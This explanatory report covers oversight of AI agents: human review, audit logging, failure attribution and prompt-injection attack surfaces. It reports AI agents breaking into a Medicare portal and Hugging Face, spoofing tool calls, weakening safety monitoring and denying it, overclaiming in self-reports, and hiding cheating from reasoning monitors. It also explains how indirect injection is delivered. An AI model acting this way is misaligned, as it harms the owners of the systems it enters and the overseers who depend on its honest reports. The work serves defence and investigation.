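Melanie Fink is a legal scholar who has written a commentary on Article 14, the AI Act's provision on human oversight. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink argues that making civil servants formally responsible for AI-assisted decisions sets them up for failure if they lack the understanding or time to influence those decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". A recruiter with 20 seconds for each of 1,500 prompts would be in much the same position.

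Limiting a reviewer's options doesn't necessarily lead people to hold anyone else more responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system limited human overseers to six, four, two or one intervention. The number of options didn't change how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were.

Asking for approval less often, and giving the reviewer better information each time, answers part of the objection because the reviewer then has a realistic chance of finding the mistake. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that organisations need people who can override a system, but that the systems penalise those people. For the recruiter, real authority would mean that refusing takes no more effort than approving, nobody sets a target for approvals per hour,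 and a manager follows up when the same mistake keeps happening.

These changes make the reviewer's job fairer, but they don't move responsibility away from the employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day and concludes that the organisation remains legally accountable. It says the fix belongs at the earlier stage where the faulty inference entered, and it treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. No court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

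An employer can test whether its reviewers have a real chance of catching mistakes by planting known ones, as Anthropic did when it changed the text of an approval prompt without changing the command behind it. The harness could mix 20 wrong rejections for invented applicants into a recruiter's queue, with no emails attached. If the recruiter catches only three, it would be unfair to blame the recruiter for the next wrong rejection. The employer should change the prompts, the workload or the agent before it relies on that approval again.

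## Recording what an agent did

Traceability means being able to establish afterwards what an agent did, what information it acted on and whose authority it acted under. It depends on records the harness makes during the run. Nobody can usefully question the agent later, because a fresh copy of the model has no memory of the run.

Suppose the invented hiring agent rejects applicant 212 for having 20 months of experience in a job that requires two years, and a recruiter approves the rejection. The applicant replies that the true figure is 26 months, and that a corrected CV was in the system on the morning of the rejection. To answer the complaint, the employer has to establish:

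- what happened
- what the agent had seen
- which rule or person permitted the action
- which version of the agent was running
- what changed outside the agent

### Which fields answer these questions

To show what an agent did, the log must record the exact tool call, its result and the time, plus identifiers for the run and the step. When many copies of the agent work at once, their entries can't be told apart without a run identifier. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format that records a call and its result as two events with the same identifier. If the connection fails before the result arrives, the log contains a call with no result, and somebody can check whether the action, such as sending an email, went through.

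Recording what the agent saw is harder. The CV in the database may have changed since the agent read it, so the harness has to keep a copy of each document as it was, or at least note its version. The harness also has to record the text that went into the model's context, since it may have shortened the document, and a source for each fact the agent stored. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping too, but only as a record of what the model wrote, since Mythos 5's written doubts had little effect on what it did.

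To show whether an action was permitted, the log needs to record which agent acted, the person or team it was acting for, the rule that the harness applied, and the details of any approval. Those details include what the reviewer saw, because an approval based on a one-line description is weaker evidence than one based on the CV.

The version covers the model, its instructions, the harness and the tools. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered, which can differ when a provider updates the model behind a name. Both fields are optional, but an employer should require them because a change of model can alter the agent's decisions even when the employer's own software stays the same.

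Finally, when an agent changes something in another system, the record should include the old and new values and any receipt from that system, because a call that returned no error may still have changed nothing.

### One log entry, bare and complete

A bare tool-call log might contain this entry for the rejection email:

```
time     12 Nov 2026, 14:32:07
tool     send_email
to       applicant 212
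status   permitted, sent
```

With the missing fields, the same entry could look like this:

```
run        job 31, applicant 212, attempt 1
step       8 of 8
time       12 Nov 2026, 14:32:07
agent      hiring-agent, acting for the recruitment team
model      requested: model-x; used: model-x, 1 October release
software   instructions 17, harness 4.2, email tool 2.0
context    full model input stored as item 90417
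facts      "20 months of experience": agent's calculation from
             CV version 1, lines 14-16, read at 08:40
           "two years required": job requirements version 2, line 3
approval   rule 4 (a person approves every rejection)
           recruiter 7; shown 14:30:13, approved 14:31:20
           reviewer's screen stored as item 90422
call       send_email, rejection text stored as item 90423
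result     mail service accepted message m-88310
effect     rejection sent; status changed to "rejected" in step 7
```

| Question | Bare entry | Complete entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | An email went to applicant 212 | The same, with its text and its place in the run |
| What had the agent seen? | No answer | Version 1 of the CV, as it was at 08:40 |
| Which rule or person permitted it? | Only that something did | Rule 4 and recruiter 7, who took 67 seconds |
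| Which version was running? | No answer | The model, instructions, harness and tool |
| What changed outside? | An email, with no receipt | The status and the email, with the mail service's receipt |

If the database shows that version 2 of the CV arrived at 11:05, the complaint is justified, because the agent and the recruiter both relied on an outdated CV. The employer can then look for other applicants who uploaded a new version that day. The bare entry would have confirmed only that the employer had sent a rejection. Even the complete entry doesn't explain why nobody fetched the new CV, and the employer would have to investigate the whole run to find out.

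### Why a complete log can still fail as evidence

A log can contain every action and still not settle a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an exact condition for when it can. The log can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure could use the log alone to get the right answer in every case the question covers. If two situations with different right answers would leave identical logs, no such procedure exists, and more careful reading won't help.

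Janssen argues that a record needs two kinds of information to pass this test. One is a label that connects an event to a legal category, such as "personal data" or "outside recipient". The other is the relation between events that the answer depends on, such as whether a message drew on a certain document or whether a permission was still in force. The table applies Janssen's four example questions to the hiring agent.

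| Question | What a bare log contains | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did personal data leave the company? | The agent sent an email | The type of content, and whether the address was external |
| Could a person have stopped the rejection? | The email went out at 14:32 | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did health information reach the hiring manager? | One agent read requests for disability adjustments, and another wrote to the manager | Whether the message drew on those requests |
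| Was the approval valid when the agent used it? | An approval existed | Whether it covered this action, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |

The question about health information is the hardest to answer because both agents acted within their permissions. Answering it requires the harness to track which sources went into each message, much as the monitor from Hossain and colleagues does for files. The harness loses that link when an agent summarises a document without keeping its sources or a person copies text from one screen to another.

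The complete entry for applicant 212 records the approval better but still leaves some of these questions unanswered. It does not label personal data. It shows that the recruiter had 67 seconds, but not whether the recruiter had the authority to refuse.

Janssen's condition is close to true by definition, since nobody can use a log to answer a question that depends on information the log lacks. Janssen acknowledges that the condition would be trivial if the logs companies keep already had the labels and relations. A planned experiment would give three groups of experts the same cases with a bare log, a log with relations only, or a log with relations and labels, but the July 2026 report has no results. The condition is easier to meet because the information doesn't all have to be in one file. If the employer's staff records show what recruiter 7 had the authority to do on 12 November, and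 they use the same identifier as the log, an investigator can combine the two.

Passing the test doesn't make a record true, because somebody may have labelled the data wrongly or left out inconvenient entries. Janssen also limits the condition to findings about particular events, so it doesn't cover fairness. No single entry can show whether the hiring agent discriminates against older applicants. To find out, the employer has to compare outcomes across many applicants, which it can do only if it lawfully holds their ages.

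### What a tamper-evident log proves

An employer facing a complaint has a motive to alter its log, and an agent with access to the log could alter it too. Tamper-evident logs make such changes visible. They use a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file and that changes completely if a single character does. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

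hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 100, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Whoever controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain from entry 100 onwards, so an outside party should hold a recent fingerprint to compare against.

Kainan and Hershman use a digital signature for a similar purpose. When an agent finishes a piece of work, such as a change to a program, software outside the agent's reach signs a statement listing the runs that produced the work and the fingerprint of each run's log. A later checkpoint verifies the signature and the fingerprints, and blocks the work if anything is missing. For the hiring agent, the harness could hold each email until a separate system has stored the log of the run that produced it.

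A valid signature proves that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the statement is true or complete, or prevent anyone from deleting the statement. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge these limits. The software that collects the events records only the calls that pass through it, so if an agent reaches a tool by another route, that call isn't recorded.

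A log that an agent can write to is poor evidence of what that agent did, even with a perfect chain of fingerprints. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The harness should therefore write the log entries, and the agent's tools should have no access to the log store or the signing key.

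Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which maintains the format they propose. Their paper describes the system but reports no results from its use. The hashes and signatures are well established, but nobody has yet shown that the whole system catches bad agent behaviour at a reasonable cost.

Comparing the agent's log with outside records can reveal missing entries. If the mail service delivered 500 messages and the log contains 499, the employer knows that one is missing, even if every signature in the log is valid.

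### The Medicare breach, and actions that cross company boundaries

When an agent acts on another organisation's system, neither side automatically has the full record. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI in September.

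The agent was an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it looked for a way in after the portal denied it certain information. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agent found a way to run commands on the server, then retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

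The best timeline comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises:

| Date (eastern Australia) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
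| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists |

OpenAI detected the breach from records of its own agents' runs, nearly eight weeks after it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had begun reviewing past activity across "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for how it had handled the response.

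The portal's operator doesn't seem to have noticed anything in the meantime. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed, but establishing what the agent had done with it in June requires the portal's own logs or OpenAI's.

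OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Both accounts covered the same actions in June, so either the review had gone further by the time of the later statement or the email had summarised it badly. OpenAI did offer supporting evidence in its email, and an organisation in Services Australia's position should ask for the underlying records as well as the other company's summary.

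Some questions need information from both the agent's operator and the owner of the system it accessed. OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system run by a Victorian health agency. OpenAI has the record of the queries but says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's access policies. This is a real case of Janssen's problem, because a record of the key's use can't show whether the use was authorised.

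In another case, the useful record belonged to an outside party, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

In practice, an ordinary employer should record each request the agent sends to an outside system in enough detail for that system's operator to find it in their own logs. The record should include the exact address, the time with its time zone, and any reference number the other system returned. Contracts with the calendar and email providers should also state how long the providers keep their logs and how quickly they will hand them over.

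### Memory that changes and runs that don't repeat

An agent's past decisions are harder to explain when it carries notes from one run to the next in a memory file. For example, the hiring agent might write in run 140 that a certain college's nursing course lasts one year, use the note in run 212, and correct it in run 300. Anyone who reads the file after that will see only the correct note, which doesn't explain the score in run 212. The harness should therefore keep every version of the file and record which run wrote it, and each run's log should identify the version it read. A missing version can be a serious gap, since editing the notes was enough to prevent most of the attacks in Anthropic's replays of the UK cybersecurity tests.

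Running the agent again can't replace these records because, as Kainan and Hershman point out, the agent can take a different path on the same request. Language models usually generate text partly at random, the provider may have replaced the model, and the web pages and database may have changed. An employer that has stored the original inputs can feed them to the same model again, which removes most of these differences but not the randomness.

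Such replays can estimate how likely an outcome was, but they can't show what happened. Anthropic's research model stopped in the original run but rarely in the replays, so an investigator with only the replays would probably have concluded that it carried on. If applicant 212 passes in nine replays out of ten, the employer knows the rejection was unusual but still needs the log to find out which lines of the CV the agent used.

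### Storage and privacy

A large AI company's logs are expensive to search. OpenAI's review of possible misalignment incidents covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to company figures reported by Information Age. An employer's logs would be much smaller. If the log stored 200 kilobytes of text for each of the hiring agent's 4,000 steps, it would take up 800 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to keep. Storing each document once and referring to it by its fingerprint would reduce the size further.

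Privacy is the harder constraint for the employer. A complete log holds the CVs of 500 people, web pages about them and the agent's judgements of them, so a thief who stole it would have all of this at once. Data-protection law generally requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, but an applicant who complains a year later needs that data to still exist. The AI Act's minimum retention periods for high-risk systems will limit how early some employers can delete their logs.

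Deletion also conflicts with tamper evidence, because removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to put only the fingerprints in the chain and keep the personal data elsewhere, where the employer can delete it. Kainan and Hershman see this as an advantage of their format, because the signed statement remains when a company has to delete the underlying log. But the employer can't recover a deleted CV from its fingerprint, and can only use the fingerprint to check whether a copy from elsewhere, such as the applicant's computer, is the version the agent read.

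Short, predictable data can be recovered from its fingerprint. A century contains about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can fingerprint them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the data before fingerprinting it prevents this, provided that the employer deletes the secret along with the data.

The employer could keep the identifiers, versions, approvals and fingerprints for several years, and delete the CVs and model inputs once the period for complaints has passed. Only the few people who investigate complaints should have access to the full text, and the employer should log who opens it.

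### Where the standards are

Kainan and Hershman wrote in October 2026 that they had found no widely adopted standard for recording where an agent's work came from. They propose their own standard, so they have an interest in saying this, but the alternatives do leave gaps.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for generative AI that give standard names to model calls, agent runs and tool calls. The conventions make it easier to combine logs from different suppliers, but in 2025 the project still labelled them as in development, so the names could change. By default, they leave out the text of messages and the details of tool calls, which can be sensitive and bulky. An employer who accepts that default loses most of the record of what the agent had seen.

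ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging that was still in draft in 2025, covers which events a system should log and how to structure them. It applies to AI systems in general, so an employer would probably still have to define fields for details such as the source of a stored fact. An older standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Janssen notes that a company can be certified under it even if its logs lack what a particular legal finding requires.

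An employer that buys a hiring agent should therefore list in the contract the log fields it needs. Before signing, it can pick one rejected applicant from a trial and ask the supplier to answer the five questions from the log alone.

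## Working out why a run went wrong

Failure attribution means identifying the step, and the agent if there are several, that caused a run to fail. It tells an employer what to fix. But "caused" is ambiguous, and investigators can easily mix up three questions:

- Where did the error first appear?
- Which step would have prevented the failure if the agent had got it right?
- Who is responsible?

The answers can all differ, as the rejection of applicant 212 shows. Suppose the full log of this invented run contains these events. In step 1, the agent read a CV in which the applicant had typed the wrong starting month for a nursing job. It correctly calculated 20 months of experience, recorded a low score and paused while the other runs finished. At 11:05 the applicant uploaded a corrected CV. The agent resumed at 14:30 with an instruction to look for a newer CV before setting any status. It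 skipped that check and proposed a rejection in step 7.

The error first appeared in step 1, in the CV. The agent couldn't have prevented it there, because it opened the right document and did the sum correctly. If the agent had looked for a newer CV in step 7, it would have prevented the rejection. The employer is mostly responsible if its staff knew from trials that the agent often skipped this check, since they could have made the harness enforce it. The log alone isn't enough to determine responsibility, which depends on what people knew and what their duties were.

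### The Who&When benchmark

Most research tries to find the step that would have prevented the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it an exact definition. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, step t was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so they look for the earliest:

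t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

The Who&When benchmark has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. This took 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per run, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the group discussed them.

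Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. The table averages the results over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | What the model reads | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | The whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One more step at a time, until it finds a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
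| Binary search | The whole log, then the half it suspects, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step where the run went wrong, but these figures, often quoted together, come from different methods. The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing, and on the longest runs (93 to 130 steps) all three methods scored close to zero. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because in some runs the harness, not an agent, produced the final answer.

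The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many runs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each method blamed each agent over all the runs of one system, and every method picked out the agent that had made the most decisive errors. So even a weak AI judge may help an employer find the component that fails most often, although it couldn't settle one applicant's complaint.

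### How much better the newer methods are

The method in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces how each step depends on earlier ones. SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), does something similar using a small open model's internal signals. The highest scores among these studies, however, come from newer models with simple prompts and no special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested these in October as a baseline in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

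| Who found the decisive step | Short runs (up to 10 steps) | Long runs (up to 130 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best recent model, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The order of the last three rows isn't reliable. FALAT's two figures come from different underlying models, and SOAP's come from half of the runs. The percentages in the last row are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 runs, so 39.3% would be just 11 runs. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of it. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be noise, but even the best methods miss about half of the decisive steps in short runs and three in five in long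 ones.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a method whose advantage over simpler ones depended on the test. AgentScope turns the log into a graph of steps, checks separately for ten types of failure, records each suspect step with its evidence, and then picks the one that best explains the outcome. Bi and colleagues tested it on 303 runs that had succeeded until they inserted faults to make them fail. AgentScope found the exact step 28% to 31% of the time, while a plain LLM judge did so 2% to 4% of the time. On Who&When, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, AgentScope was no better than reading the log step by step.

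The inserted faults came from the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which probably helped it. The correct answer is also defined differently in the two datasets. Who&When generally labels the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, which may come later in the same chain. In applicant 212's run, one method could name step 1 and another step 7, and both answers would be reasonable. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for some of this ambiguity by accepting more than one agent or step as correct.

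Accuracy figures also need to be compared with those of a simple rule. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on the runs they tested. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the convention was to label the point where it did. A supplier could therefore advertise 80% accuracy on such data for a tool that always names the last step without reading the log.

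Very long logs are even harder to diagnose, because a judge tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. Raj, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), using 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens. Over three further turns, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its own answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.471 to 0.608. When they only asked it to reconsider, it scored 0.479. For GPT-5.5, though, both requests worked equally well. On short logs, the extra turns often made the judge change a right answer to a wrong one.

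Human investigators have the same problem with large incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files. Raj and colleagues note that on each pass, the investigators found evidence they had missed earlier.

### Following an error back through the steps

The step that looks worst is often a consequence of an earlier mistake. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its failed attempts to recover looked more like errors than the click did. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination".

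Dependency search deals with it by asking where each step got its information. FALAT works roughly like this:

1. A model writes down how the task should have gone, based on the instructions, the tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the steps yet, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it.
2. It marks the steps that depart from this expectation.
3. For each pair of marked steps, it decides whether the later one builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, introduces a new error or doesn't use it at all.
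4. It drops the steps whose effects never reached the final answer, and follows the others back towards their source.
5. For the three strongest suspects, it asks whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer, and picks the earliest one that passes.
6. It compares that step with its neighbours, in case one of them fits better.

In applicant 212's run, the low score in step 5 builds on the figure of 20 months. Although the score looks like the mistake, the search for the cause therefore goes back to the calculation in step 2 and then to the CV. If the agent had also misread a web page that no later step used, the search would exclude that error.

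The links between steps seem to improve accuracy. Without the labels between steps, FALAT's accuracy at finding the exact faulty step fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. *DeFA* (2026), a later method that also follows dependencies, beat seven other methods by 7.6 to 9.8 points on Who&When. It also lost accuracy when its developers removed the links.

Dependency search assumes that the log contains what each step relied on and that a few steps explain the failure. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that FALAT can miss links between distant steps and may do badly when many errors interact. FALAT also relies on a model's judgment at nearly every stage, and it never reruns the agent to check whether a correction would have worked.

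Better logs reduce the guesswork. If the harness records a source for each fact, ordinary code can follow many of the links. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collected 220 failed runs, with full records, from systems that researchers can rerun. According to Zheng and colleagues, it showed that complete records can substantially improve attribution.

### Changing a step and running the agent again

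An investigator who only reads a log can't tell whether a mistake caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a step in an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the system to the moment before that step, changing only that step, and letting the agent continue.

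One such rerun isn't enough. Because the model's output is partly random, the agent may make different decisions at every later step, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out. It might also have succeeded on a second try without any correction. The investigator therefore needs several reruns with the correction and several without it:

effect of the correction = success rate with it − success rate without it

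*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this measure to compare 13 models as investigators. The 62 failed runs came from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. For each run, every model chose one step and a replacement action for it, and the original agent then continued from there five times. As a control, the agent also continued five times from the same point with its original action.

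The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the weakest by 32.3, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired. As a control, Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a random step, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time with no correction, so without this control a useless diagnosis would have looked right in more than a quarter of reruns.

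Their results also show that a failure can have more than one good repair. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email or none at all. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five in the control. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from zero to three. A replay shows that a correction works, but it doesn't prove that the corrected step was where the error began.

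For applicant 212, the employer could restore a test copy of the system as it was at 14:30, with both versions of the CV and a fake mail service. It could then let the agent continue from that point 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the harness fetching the newer CV first. Suppose the applicant gets an interview in 6 of the unchanged reruns and 19 of the corrected ones. That difference of 65 percentage points would be strong evidence that the skipped check mattered. The 6 successes would also suggest that the agent sometimes makes the check unprompted, so other applicants who sent a new CV that day may have had a different result.

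All this assumes that the restored copy matches the original, which is hard to achieve. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random, then restored copies of them. With a tool failure rate of 5%, the copies of 9 of the 24 states continued differently from the original run, and with a rate of 20%, the copies of 20 did. The saved states didn't include the system's place in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that place fixed the problem. Comparing copies of the same state wouldn't have exposed it, because they always agreed with one another. The final result was the same in every case, and a fixed program stood in for the AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

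The corrected history also has to match the restored system. If the employer changes "20 months" to "26 months" in the agent's notes but leaves the old score in the database, the agent faces a contradiction that never occurred in the real run.

Some failed runs have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failed runs in simulated customer service for the earliest action after which the right outcome was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent stopped or handed over to a human while it could still have succeeded. In those cases, an investigator would learn more by asking why the agent stopped than by looking for a wrong action.

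Replay is easier for workflows with fixed components than for agents that choose their own steps. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, which writes rules for what each component should produce, finds the components whose output broke those rules, changes the workflow and runs it again. FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the failures in its test.

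A model can explain failures well without being good at preventing them. In the simulated shop, GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections gained 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run, but 30.6 when it had to step in live. Three other models showed no clear gap between the two conditions. An employer choosing a model to monitor live runs should test it on runs that are still in progress.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

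Asking the agent what happened is the quickest way to investigate a failure, but the agent is likely to repeat any false belief as fact, because its account comes from the same context as the mistake. The hiring agent, for example, would repeat its false claim that applicant 212 had 20 months of experience.

Agents' reports also leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports from 5,115 sessions with the session logs and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Leaving actions out isn't dishonest in itself, since a typical session had 59 and few readers would want them all listed. But the action that made a run go wrong may well be among those left out.

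Agents' reports of their own work can also be inaccurate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned behaviour found. That figure is a share of the misaligned behaviour, not of all self-reports. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it.

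Asking a model how it usually behaves is no more reliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they present corrections to their own work. They chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of answers, but made such an admission in only 22.9% of observed cases.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is usually better evidence than its report afterwards. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o watch a stronger model learning to cheat on programming tests. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating they measured when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. A line such as "I'll skip the CV check to save time" could save an investigator hours of work.

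Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to hide that intention and kept cheating. They therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

Even without such a penalty, written reasoning can leave out what drove a model's answer, according to studies cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. If the hiring agent's reasoning mentions skipping a check, that is a good lead, but the agent may also have skipped one without mentioning it. An employer should also ask its supplier whether training penalised or rewarded the content of the reasoning, because that affects how much an investigator can infer when the reasoning doesn't mention something.

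### An order of work for an investigator

It makes sense to start with what changed in the outside world and work backwards, because those facts don't depend on the agent's account.

1. **Establish the outside effects.** Get them from the mail service, the database and the calendar. Hold any related emails that haven't gone out yet, and save the logs and memory files before anything overwrites them.
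2. **Find the call that produced each effect.** Check who or what approved it, and what the reviewer saw.
3. **Rule out the harness and the tools.** Look for failed model calls, default values, shortened documents and changes of version. If the harness filled in "rejected" after a failed call, there is no point in analysing the agent's reasoning.
4. **List the facts behind the call and trace each one back.** At every step, ask whether the agent received the false fact or created it. For applicant 212, the trail runs from the email to the status, the score, the 20 months and the first version of the CV.
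5. **Note every missed chance to catch the error.** These are the points where contrary evidence was available or a check should have run. They are often easier to fix than the original mistake.
6. **Read the agent's reasoning and report.** Leaving them until now makes it less likely that the agent's story will steer the search. Treat anything new in them as a lead to check against the log.
7. **Identify the first unsupported belief.** This is the earliest point at which the agent relied on something that its evidence didn't support, or no longer supported. The 20 months had support at 08:40 and lost it at 11:05, so the first unsupported belief is in step 7, where the agent treated the morning's figure as current.

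If the case is serious enough to justify the effort, the investigator can then test that belief by replaying the run with a control. Otherwise, the investigator should report it as the most likely explanation, and the employer should search the other 499 runs for the same pattern before changing anything.

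## Finding where hostile instructions can reach an agent

An agent can also fail because someone attacks it. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can influence it, and almost every new tool adds to it. How much harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's privilege, meaning what it is technically able to read, change or send.

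### Why a model can take a document for a command

The model processes its whole context as a single stream of text, so the developer's instructions reach it in the same form as a stranger's CV. The harness can add labels to mark where a CV begins and ends, but the labels are also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the words between them only as information. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

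Older software is open to a similar attack called SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that natural language is too flexible for the strict format checks that protect a database.

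In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, for example to make a customer-service chatbot break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content the system will later read while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where invisible text on a web page could take effect when the chatbot read the page. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program.

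Indirect injection is the bigger concern for most agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent. Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can leave them where a search will find them, email them, or trick a user into pasting them. The instructions can be inside an image or in code. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

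### What each tool adds

| Tool | New text that can enter | New harm that can follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading files and email | Anything a stranger can submit or send | A false summary, score or recommendation |
| Browsing | Any page the agent opens, including parts that people don't see | Requests to an attacker's address, which can carry data |
| Memory | Notes from earlier runs or other agents | An injection that affects later runs |
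| Code execution | Downloaded packages, program output and error messages | Anything the account running the code can do |
| Sending messages | Replies from outside | Leaks, fraud in the user's name, and copies of the injection sent to others |
| Payment | Invoices, shop pages and payment requests | Lost money |

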